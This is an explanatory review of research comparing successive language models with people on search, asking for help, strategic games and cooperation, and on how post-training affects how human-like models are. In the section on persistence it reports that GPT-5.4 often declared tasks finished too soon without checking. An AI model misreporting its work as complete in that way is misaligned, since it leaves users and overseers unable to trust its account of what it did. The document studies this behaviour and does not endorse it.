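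Perfect play in the game succeeds 67.8% of the time, while people and the best models succeeded about 61% of the time. But every model chose its evidence less well than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one of the set-ups tested. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from choosing it badly by only 3.0. A model can therefore match people's success rate by making better use of worse evidence, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what people look at before they decide. The number of presses was fixed, so the game doesn't show whether models would stop looking at the right time.

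In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), people and language models repeatedly chose among options with unknown payouts. The models explored more than people at first and less towards the end. Some models that reasoned before choosing behaved much like people when the payouts stayed fixed, but less so when the payouts changed over time.

*EconEvals* (2025) compares releases more clearly, though it does not compare them with people. Its agents had to find the best set of products to buy on a budget by trial and error. On the medium and hard versions, OpenAI's o4-mini tried a larger share of new combinations than the earlier o3-mini, and GPT-5 tried a larger share than o4-mini. But exploration was not clearly related to score, so the increase may be a change in habit more than in skill.

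### GPT-5 kept going and GPT-5.4 stopped early

The trend towards more exploration did not continue in every later release. In *SpatialWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) had agents use only what they could see to carry out tasks in simulated homes and streets, such as putting rotten lettuce in the bin. Of the 609 tasks that both models attempted, GPT-5 completed 78 and the newer GPT-5.4 completed 40.

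GPT-5 took a median of 7 steps when it succeeded and 22 when it failed. For GPT-5.4, the medians were 3.5 and 11. In one task, the agent had to turn on a laptop and check that it was on. GPT-5.4 stopped after 2 steps and failed, while GPT-5 carried on for 18 and succeeded.

The medians for successful tasks exaggerate the difference somewhat if GPT-5.4 mainly solved the short ones, but the failures show a similar difference. In the environments with comparable records, 32.4% of GPT-5.4's failures came from declaring the task finished too soon and 48.5% from giving up. GPT-5 ran out of steps in 63.6% of its failures.

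More persistence isn't always better. GPT-5's successful runs were less efficient than GPT-5.4's, and some of its extra searching would have been wasteful in a task with a real charge for each step. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that some models finish long exploration tasks too early and others too late. People designed and checked the tasks in Gao and colleagues' study, but it had no human baseline, so it can't show which model's persistence was closer to a person's.

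Training may explain some of these differences. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested how models explored freely after being trained to complete tasks. Because of this training, one small model, Qwen3-4B, discovered 18.8% of checkpoints, down from 28.5%. It isn't known whether training had a similar effect on GPT-5.4.

### Asking, refusing and holding back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of how releases differ in asking for help. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version has a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting instructions, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always asks or never asks scores zero.

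| OpenAI model | All pairs | Missing detail | Ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 43.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 60.5% | 33.3% |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o overall, but GPT-5.1 lost over half of that gain, and GPT-5.5 ended up only slightly ahead of GPT-5. The last two columns show the cases where a question would be most natural. Each column is based on 30 to 39 pairs, with one attempt per task, so a ten-point difference between two models could easily be chance.

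The small gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to come from holding back more reliably. When GPT-5 could complete the sound version of a task, it correctly held back on the flawed version 66.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5. Claude and Gemini models did improve in this way, although those comparisons also mix models from different tiers of each developer's range.

Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally correct, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model asks more often. Their agents work for a user who wants the task done. John's agent, by contrast, would have to decide whom to ask, and whether a friend who wants the same flat would tell the truth. The scores measure how well a model's responses match the right answer rather than what people do, and people often guess when they should ask.

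### Caution or planning

Post-training could make agents wait and ask for help even when they aren't planning. Developers reward assistants for pointing out drawbacks, avoiding hasty commitments and checking what the user wants. An agent with these habits might tell John to wait because that sounds like careful advice.

Some evidence fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that agents held back correctly in 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only asked for information. An agent that considered consequences should be more careful when a mistake might be impossible to undo. But the two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison isn't a clean test. GPT-5.4's early stopping is harder to explain by caution alone, because although giving up might be cautious, the model also declared tasks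 finished without checking.

Varying the number of chances John has left would help separate planning from caution as well as from fussiness, because a merely cautious agent would wait about equally often however many chances remained. The researcher should also vary how much the agent loses by waiting, and tell it the range of values later homes may have so that it can work out when waiting is worthwhile.

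An agent might also have learned to associate the words "more chances" with waiting. The researcher can check this by giving it plenty of chances but telling it that all later homes will be worse. An agent that plans ahead should accept the home it is currently offered.

The important measure is how much an agent's choices change between conditions, not how often it waits overall. Suppose one agent waits 55% of the time in every condition, while another waits 20% of the time when waiting is harmful and 90% when it helps. If the two conditions are equally common, both agents average 55%, but only the second is responding to the situation. GPT-4 did badly on this measure in the crystal game.

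Newer models may do better. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had agents search a grid where revealing hidden squares used energy. As the share of hidden squares rose, GPT-5 mini's average use of the revealing action rose steadily from 0 to 2.6 per game. The action is available only when the game has hidden squares, so the zero is automatic, and each setting had only five games. Still, the later increase is what one would expect from an agent that searches more when more is hidden.

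The same method works for asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can search for an answer itself or pay a person for one. The agent should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. Once it has asked and is waiting for a reply, another search is worthwhile only if

cost of a search < q × (fee + expected cost of waiting for the person),

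where q is the chance that the search succeeds. Suppose a search costs 2, the fee is 6 and the expected wait costs 2. The agent should keep searching while q is above 25%. If the fee falls to 2, it should stop once q falls to 50%. A researcher could vary the fee and the delay for agents and people alike, and compare how much each group's choices change. People probably won't follow the formula exactly, so an agent meant to represent them should depart from it in the same direction and by a similar amount.

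## Strategic play in games across model generations

Games require much more thought about an opponent than waiting for a better home or asking a friend for advice, and economists have decades of data on how people play them. A player who anticipates others better should win more contests, but in games where everyone can gain by cooperating, an agent might use the same skill to help the group or to exploit it.

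### Rock-paper-scissors against predictable opponents

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Opponents can't exploit a player who does this, but the player wins only a third of rounds on average. To win more often, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves, which makes the repeated game a good test of anticipation.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller, open model. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed bots, and each model played every bot 20 times. A win added 3 points and a loss subtracted 1.

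Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the player's last move. Others tracked the player's habits and countered the move they predicted.

GPT-5.1 and both Gemini models won more often than people against the fixed-rule bots. Their advantage was clearest against two of the more complex bots, where people did little better than chance. No player exploited the most complex bot. The three models found patterns much sooner than people, but people who played long enough eventually won about as often. Much of the gap in overall win rate therefore comes from how fast the players learned.

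GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect the model could not make good use of a long history of moves.

### What the players seemed to keep track of

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly revises short programs, to study how the players chose their moves. Each program predicts a player's next move from the game so far, and the system selects for programs that are simple and predict well. For each type of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

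All the programs had two parts. One part learned which moves had paid off in the past. The other part predicted what the opponent would do next, and it differed between players:

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move comes after each previous move | 3 × 3 = 9 |
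| GPT-5.1 | The same kind of record with a further condition | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |

Suppose a bot usually plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeats. It plays each move a third of the time, so knowing the three frequencies doesn't help predict its next move. A nine-entry table of how often each move follows each of the three moves will show that paper follows rock about 90% of the time. A player with this table can counter the bot's most likely next move, for example by playing scissors after the bot plays rock, and win about 90% of rounds.

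People could still learn to beat this bot through the other part of their program, which records how well each move has scored after each pair of previous moves. But a player would have to learn the right reply to each of the nine possible pairs separately, which may be why people took longer to reach a similar win rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's program also learned from moves it had not played, by calculating what they would have scored.

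All the programs were level 1, meaning that they predicted the opponent without considering that the opponent might be predicting them. The stronger models kept a more detailed record of the opponent than people did, but they reasoned no deeper in level-k terms, although Wang and colleagues describe them as capable of deeper strategic behaviour. A detailed record works well against a bot with a fixed rule, but beating a bot that predicts the player takes another step of reasoning, and both people and models generally won less often against those bots.

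The programs don't prove that people or models keep such tables, since a different process could produce the same choices. They also describe an average person, and an expert player might track much more. But the program fitted to people predicted the models less accurately than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. An agent can therefore win about as often as a person while making different moves.

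### From playing at chance to beating people

Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play at rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4 in that study could pick up basic patterns but did worse than people. The games lasted only ten rounds, so the two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from having longer to learn.

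*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested models released between these two groups, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models played 50-round matches against two bots that human subjects had faced earlier. The "stay" bot usually repeated a winning move. The "switch" bot usually changed to the move it had just beaten after a win and repeated its own move after a loss.

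On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the stay bot and 6.4 wins behind the switch bot. People finished 2.0 wins ahead of the stay bot and 6.4 wins ahead of the switch bot.

Much of this is explained by the models' most common habit, which was to switch after a loss to the move that their last one would have beaten. Suppose a model loses with scissors against rock and switches to paper. It beats the stay bot, which plays rock again, but loses to the switch bot, which moves to scissors. Against the switch bot, the same habit then leads to another loss. Unlike people, the models hardly changed their habits to suit the bot.

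If Zheng and colleagues had used only the stay bot, the models would have looked better than people at anticipating an opponent. A single habit that happens to beat one bot is less likely to explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested models against many different bots. In the earlier study, by Zheng and colleagues, each model also played each bot only three times, so the scores for individual models are rough. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 finished an average of 20 wins behind the switch bot, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

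Together, the three studies make it likely that models have become much better at exploiting predictable opponents, but no study tested both old and new models on the same games.

### Guessing further ahead than people

In the guessing game, each player picks a number and tries to be closest to a fraction of the average of all the numbers picked. In *Strategizing with AI*, published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave 16 versions of the game to five models and collected 50 answers from each model per version. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Llama 4 Maverick (Meta). Dolan (2026) reports the main results in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*.

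If level-0 players average 50 and the target is a fraction p of the average, a guess g corresponds to

k = ln(50 / g) / ln(1 / p)

steps of reasoning. Applying this formula to the average guesses gives the following:

| Target | Player | Average guess | Steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the average | People | 36.73 | 0.8 |
| Two-thirds of the average | Model with the highest guesses | 22.24 | 2.0 |
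| Two-thirds of the average | Model with the lowest guesses | 2.80 | 7.1 |
| Half of the average | People | about 27 | 0.9 |
| Half of the average | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 2.0 |
| Half of the average | Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 4.6 |

The guessing game is one of the best-known experiments in economics, so a model could skip these steps and guess a low number because its training text contained the textbook answer of 0. The models did at least respond to changes in the rules. When the target depended on the highest guess instead of the average, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o guessed much higher, as people do.

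Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model guessed close to 0, while the smaller ones often guessed at least as high as people. That doesn't make the small models good stand-ins for people, because a model that picks numbers at random will also average about 50.

With only two players, the game has a much easier solution. The average of two guesses is halfway between them, and the target is two-thirds of that average, so the lower guess is always closer. If the guesses are 20 and 60, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, so 20 wins. A player who guesses 0 can't lose, whatever the other player does. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

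The models guessed low in this version too, but none of them identified the dominant strategy in their written explanations. They kept estimating what the other player would do, even though the best guess doesn't depend on it. An agent that reasons like this may play well in familiar games and still miss an easy answer in a simulated market whose rules allow one.

### Winning against real guesses

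In the two-thirds game, a low guess is closer to the theoretical prediction but may be too low to beat real people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 20 models play against recorded human guesses. The models saw the group's average from each earlier round and tried to get closest to the next target.

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that does not reason before answering, tied for the highest win rate, at 17% of its sessions. The newer GPT-5.4 won 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 won 15% and Claude Opus 5 won 16%.

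These win rates are hard to judge without knowing how often a typical person wins. In a group of ten with one winner, for example, the average player wins only 10% of the time. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, and there is no sign that later GPT models are better at beating people in this game.

One possible reason is that the newer GPT models expect too much reasoning from others. Huang and colleagues also asked each model for a first-round guess and measured how far the guesses would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. The distance was 25.1 for GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. If a model always guesses 0, this distance equals the average human guess, which is about 37 in other experiments. So both newer models seem to have nearly always guessed 0 in the first round.

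Getting better at beating bots therefore doesn't make a model better at every game. A player can do well against a bot with a fixed rule by working out the rule, but doing well against a group of people depends on knowing how far most of them will reason.

### When free-riding pays

In a social dilemma, each player can gain at the group's expense. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so someone who plays only once and cares only about their own points should defect.

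If the game is repeated, defecting can be a mistake. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, an agent would earn:

| Plan | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 |

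An agent that always defects earns less than half as much as it could, though it does as well as possible against an opponent who always defects. So a fall in cooperation from one generation to the next could mean either that agents play better or that they defect out of habit and play worse.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, which produced 826,990 decisions. In the cooperation games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

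The fairest comparisons between generations are among the smaller models, which all played each other:

| Line of models | Earliest | Next | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

Cooperation fell sharply across generations of OpenAI's small models, while it rose almost sevenfold in Google's. Defections rose from about 50% of choices in GPT-4o Mini to 94% in GPT-5 Mini. This is a very large change, but it is slightly less than double, so Affonso is mistaken in warning that a company upgrading from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

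Better reading of opponents does not seem to explain why the small GPT-5 models defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1.0% of the time after its opponent defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% and 4.5% of the time, respectively, which is close to tit-for-tat. An agent that ignores its opponent's moves can't take advantage of opponents who reward cooperation.

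GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the collapse did not occur in every later OpenAI release. But Affonso tested GPT-5.4 and eight other large models only against fixed strategies, once per combination of game and opponent. Because most models cooperate more with opponents who cooperate, some of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini may come from their different opponents. The same problem affects the comparison between Anthropic's small Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models, which cooperated 69% to 72% of the time.

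Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts how much it cooperates better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. This fits Anthropic's larger models, which behave alike. Knowing the developer is less useful for OpenAI's models, whose cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's, which range from 8.3% to 56.8%, so a researcher who uses either company's models needs to know the exact release.

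### Cooperation in the last round

Two models with similar cooperation rates may cooperate at different times. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth and final round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth.

In experiments with people, cooperation in the last round usually settles between 10% and 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore cooperated much more than people do in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less and showed no variation.

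Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour resembles the plan that earned the most against tit-for-tat, so it is a better example of strategic play than GPT-5 Nano's constant defection. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since its written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he accepts that the model may just not tend to work backwards from the end of the game.

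### Reasoning models and the common pot

Public-goods games extend the dilemma to groups. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor before everyone shares it equally. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and multiplied contributions by 1.6. If all seven share a pot, a player gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token they contribute.

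In each of 15 rounds, the agents could also choose between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared the results with an earlier human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues:

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
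| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than GPT-4o and much less than people. This was not necessarily a more profitable strategy. The o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48.1.

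Punishment can also make contributing the selfish choice for an agent that expects it. When six others contribute, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 20 − 20 × 1.6/7, or about 15.4 tokens, compared with contributing them. If each of the others then spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. An agent that would rather free-ride can join the group without punishment. o1-mini chose the group with punishment only 28% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

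Longer reasoning alone can't explain the reasoning models' low contributions, because o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. That increase is uncertain, however, because contributions at high effort varied widely. Llama 3.3's average contribution was closest to people's, but it almost never punished anybody. People maintained cooperation partly by punishing free-riders, so a simulation with Llama 3.3 could match people's contributions and still poorly predict what happens if a city abolishes fines.

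Later releases do not show a steady trend in public-goods games either. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between models' first contributions and people's on a scale of 0 to 100. It rose from 21.3 for GPT-4.1 to 41.8 for GPT-5.4, but was only 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also rose from 23.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.2 for Claude Opus 5. The distances don't show whether a model gave more or less than people did.

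### Two descriptions of the same game

A model's cooperation can also depend on how the researcher describes the game. Zheng and colleagues described a one-round prisoner's dilemma in two ways. They told some players that the game would last exactly one round, and others that it would continue after each round with a probability of 0.

People cooperated about equally often whether they were told that the game had one round or that it had zero probability of continuing (10.3% and 9.2%). The models cooperated 16.2% of the time under the first description and 33.3% under the second. Claude 3.5 went from 37.5% to 100%. Mentioning continuation seems to have encouraged some models to cooperate, even though the game had no chance of continuing.

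When the game continued with a probability of 75%, the models cooperated 37.8% of the time on average, and people 37.6%. But the models' average included Claude 3.5 at 98.7%, Claude 3.7 at 65.9%, o1 at 4.3% and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.8%. Only GPT-4o, at 36.6%, was close to the human rate. A researcher who pooled several developers' models could therefore match the human average even though most of them behave unlike people.

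### Contracts and other ways to restore cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. When they played only once, all six models consistently defected, whether large or small and with or without reasoning. In human experiments reviewed by Affonso, about 37% of people cooperated in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

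This result is compatible with the high cooperation that Affonso found in Gemini 3 models, because those models also defected once no further rounds remained. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents selfish goals, so the agents defected partly because they were following instructions.

They then changed the games to let agents play the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract. Contracts and mediators worked best at getting agents to cooperate. Repeated play helped when the partner stayed the same, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed.

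A contract can lead even completely selfish agents to cooperate. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agents agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 1.5. An agent that defects against a cooperator then gets 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

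The agents mostly justified their decisions by self-interest, so their cooperation under a contract was also strategic. Using them to predict how much a contract would help people could overstate the effect. If a contract raised cooperation to 90% among both agents and people, the simulated effect would be 90 percentage points but the real effect would be only 53, because none of the agents and 37% of the people would have cooperated without it.

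### Selfish instructions in large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many agents follow selfish instructions. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas, some for selfish users and some for users who cared about the group. Each model then turned its strategies into programs, which the researchers could run in groups of up to 256 without calling the model again for every move.

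Group outcomes got worse as the share of selfish strategies grew, but more so for some models than others. In the public-goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups using only GPT-5.4 Mini's did almost as badly as possible. So a simulated person described as "selfish" in the agent's profile may behave quite differently depending on the model.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. In the public-goods game, groups of 4 ended up with 65% of the possible gain from cooperation, but groups of 64 got only 4%, partly because players gain more by free-riding in a large group. Contributions double in this game, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 2/4, or 0.5, in a group of 4, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64.

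All three models are recent and come from different developers, so the study can't show whether newer generations produce worse outcomes than older ones. It also has no human baseline. Real users might copy successful neighbours less readily, or object to selfish behaviour even when it succeeds.

### Similar skill and different willingness to cooperate

Affonso's data can also be used to compare cooperation with competitive skill. Across the 25 models, scores for strategic depth, based on guessing games and similar tasks, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, and coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The models also bid close to truthfully in Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding truthfully a dominant strategy. The models did not differ systematically by developer on these measures.

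Affonso suggests that all the models learned similar mathematics and logic from their training text, while each developer's post-training shaped cooperation differently. That is plausible, but the study included no base models to test it.

The scores show that models from different developers have similar strategic skills, but not that those skills have improved. The evidence for improvement comes mainly from rock-paper-scissors, where models went from playing at chance to beating people at finding patterns. Cooperation has no comparable trend, so researchers must measure it again for each release. In a simulated community, GPT-4o Mini agents would cooperate about half the time. If GPT-5 Mini agents replaced them, cooperation would almost disappear, even though the people being simulated had not changed.

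## How model size, generation and assistant training affect the match with human behaviour

Comparisons between releases, such as GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, mix the effects of size, training text and assistant training. Several larger studies come closer to separating these effects, mostly by comparing open models with their base models.

### Human-like errors that faded in 2023

Almost since researchers began using language models to simulate people, there has been a worry that better models make worse stand-ins. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested models on 150 puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and 50 questions with a false premise, such as where whales have their gills. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker.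 The tempting answer for the price of the rice cooker is $160, but the correct answer is $80.

Human-like errors appeared as models grew, then nearly disappeared with the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-1 and GPT-2 mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting but wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles and got only 10.5% of all 200 items right. ChatGPT got 79.5% of the items right, and GPT-4 got 97%.

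Size is probably not the whole explanation. When Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples before the questions, the same GPT-3 model answered 77.5% correctly, almost as many as ChatGPT. They suspect OpenAI trained the later models to work through problems in steps.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated participants in four classic experiments. In three of them, including a bargaining game and a study of obedience, larger models matched the human results more closely. In the fourth, participants estimated obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With some newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave perfectly correct answers. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from training assistants to be more truthful, because the earlier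 GPT models didn't seem to have it.

### Scoring models on recorded human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of that suspicion in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The tasks include gambles, economic games, moral dilemmas and deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. The researchers scored the models only on responses from a reserved tenth of the participants in each dataset, with a maximum of 100 participants per dataset.

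Each transcript records what one participant saw and did, in order. For each response, the researchers take the probability p that the model gave to it and compute −ln(p). This value is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The average of these values is the model's *negative log-likelihood*, and a lower average means a closer match.

Suppose that seven out of ten sellers accept £100 for a bicycle and three wait:

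| Model's probability of "accept" | Penalty for each seller who accepts | Penalty for each seller who waits | Average penalty | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 88% | 0.13 | 2.12 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 70% |

A model gets the lowest average penalty when the probability it gives each choice matches the share of people who make that choice. A model that correctly identifies the most common choice but gives it too high a probability can do worse than a coin toss.

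Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions that developers trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. They report the gap as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for image training.

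They also followed Alibaba's Qwen models over four generations. The base models got better at predicting people, but the average loss from instruction training grew:

| Generation | Loss from instruction training (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are all small by convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small, but a small d can accompany a sizeable error in a simulated total because much of the spread in the penalties comes from people's own unpredictability. If the base model gives the true 70% for the bicycle and the assistant gives 76%, d is about 0.02. If the assistant gives 88%, d is about 0.16, and a simulation would overstate acceptances by 18 percentage points. Real experiments are more varied than this example, so the conversion is only a guide to scale.

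Because the base models were improving, an assistant could fall further behind its own base model and still predict people better than its predecessor did. The growing gap therefore doesn't show that the newest assistants predict people worse than older ones. For a researcher who can only use assistants, the comparison with older assistants matters more.

Overconfidence can't be the only reason post-trained models match people's choices less well. Assistants do tend to give less varied answers than base models, but a model that only becomes surer of the same favourite gets a worse penalty while predicting just as many choices correctly. Binz and colleagues measured how often each model's favourite matched the person's choice in experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models got fewer right as well. They must therefore sometimes have switched to a different favourite.

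The loss was largest in language tasks and reasoning problems. Binz and colleagues suggest that people solve reasoning problems with rules of thumb, which base models learn from text and then lose when they are trained to give correct answers. This would fit the 2023 puzzle results. The kind of post-training matters, though, since Centaur, which researchers trained on human choices, predicted people better even on new tasks. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

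### One round or many

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar disadvantage in games, but only once a game was under way. They compared 120 base models with their assistant versions on 10,050 human decisions. The people were bargaining over a sum of money, buying from a seller who might lie, negotiating a price, or playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The better model in each pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did.

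Leaving out comparisons where neither model predicted people well or either one rarely gave a valid answer, base models won 213 and assistants won 22. Splitting the games by round gives a different picture, as do two further tests on one-off decisions:

| Task | Base model won | Assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
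| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Buying from a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Buying from a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-off two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to human raters' preferences, which lead assistant training to favour answers that look fair, cooperative and sensible. People often retaliate after an insulting offer, but raters would not endorse that, so assistants fail to predict it. In one-off games nobody has anything to retaliate for, and people stay closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium. Their choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for the assistants' predictions and 0.28 for the base models', so leaning towards theory helped the assistants predict people's choices there.

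Base models matched human behaviour better about five times as often as assistant-trained models did, whether both received plain text or both received the assistant's chat format, so prompt format doesn't explain their advantage. That advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

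The change after the first round may have another cause. Earlier rounds show a player's habits, and someone who has refused three low offers will probably refuse a fourth. Base models are trained only to predict text, so they may be better at continuing such a pattern, whether or not they represent anything like retaliation. Shapira and colleagues do not establish which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

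The advantage of base models could be smaller in simulations than in prediction tests, because agents in a simulation produce the whole history themselves and have no real person's pattern to continue. Results on Psych-201 may have the same limitation, because its transcripts also include each person's earlier responses.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that overestimates every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points has the same correlation as one that gets them all right, so a model that outperformed others in this study could still produce too many buyers in a simulated market.

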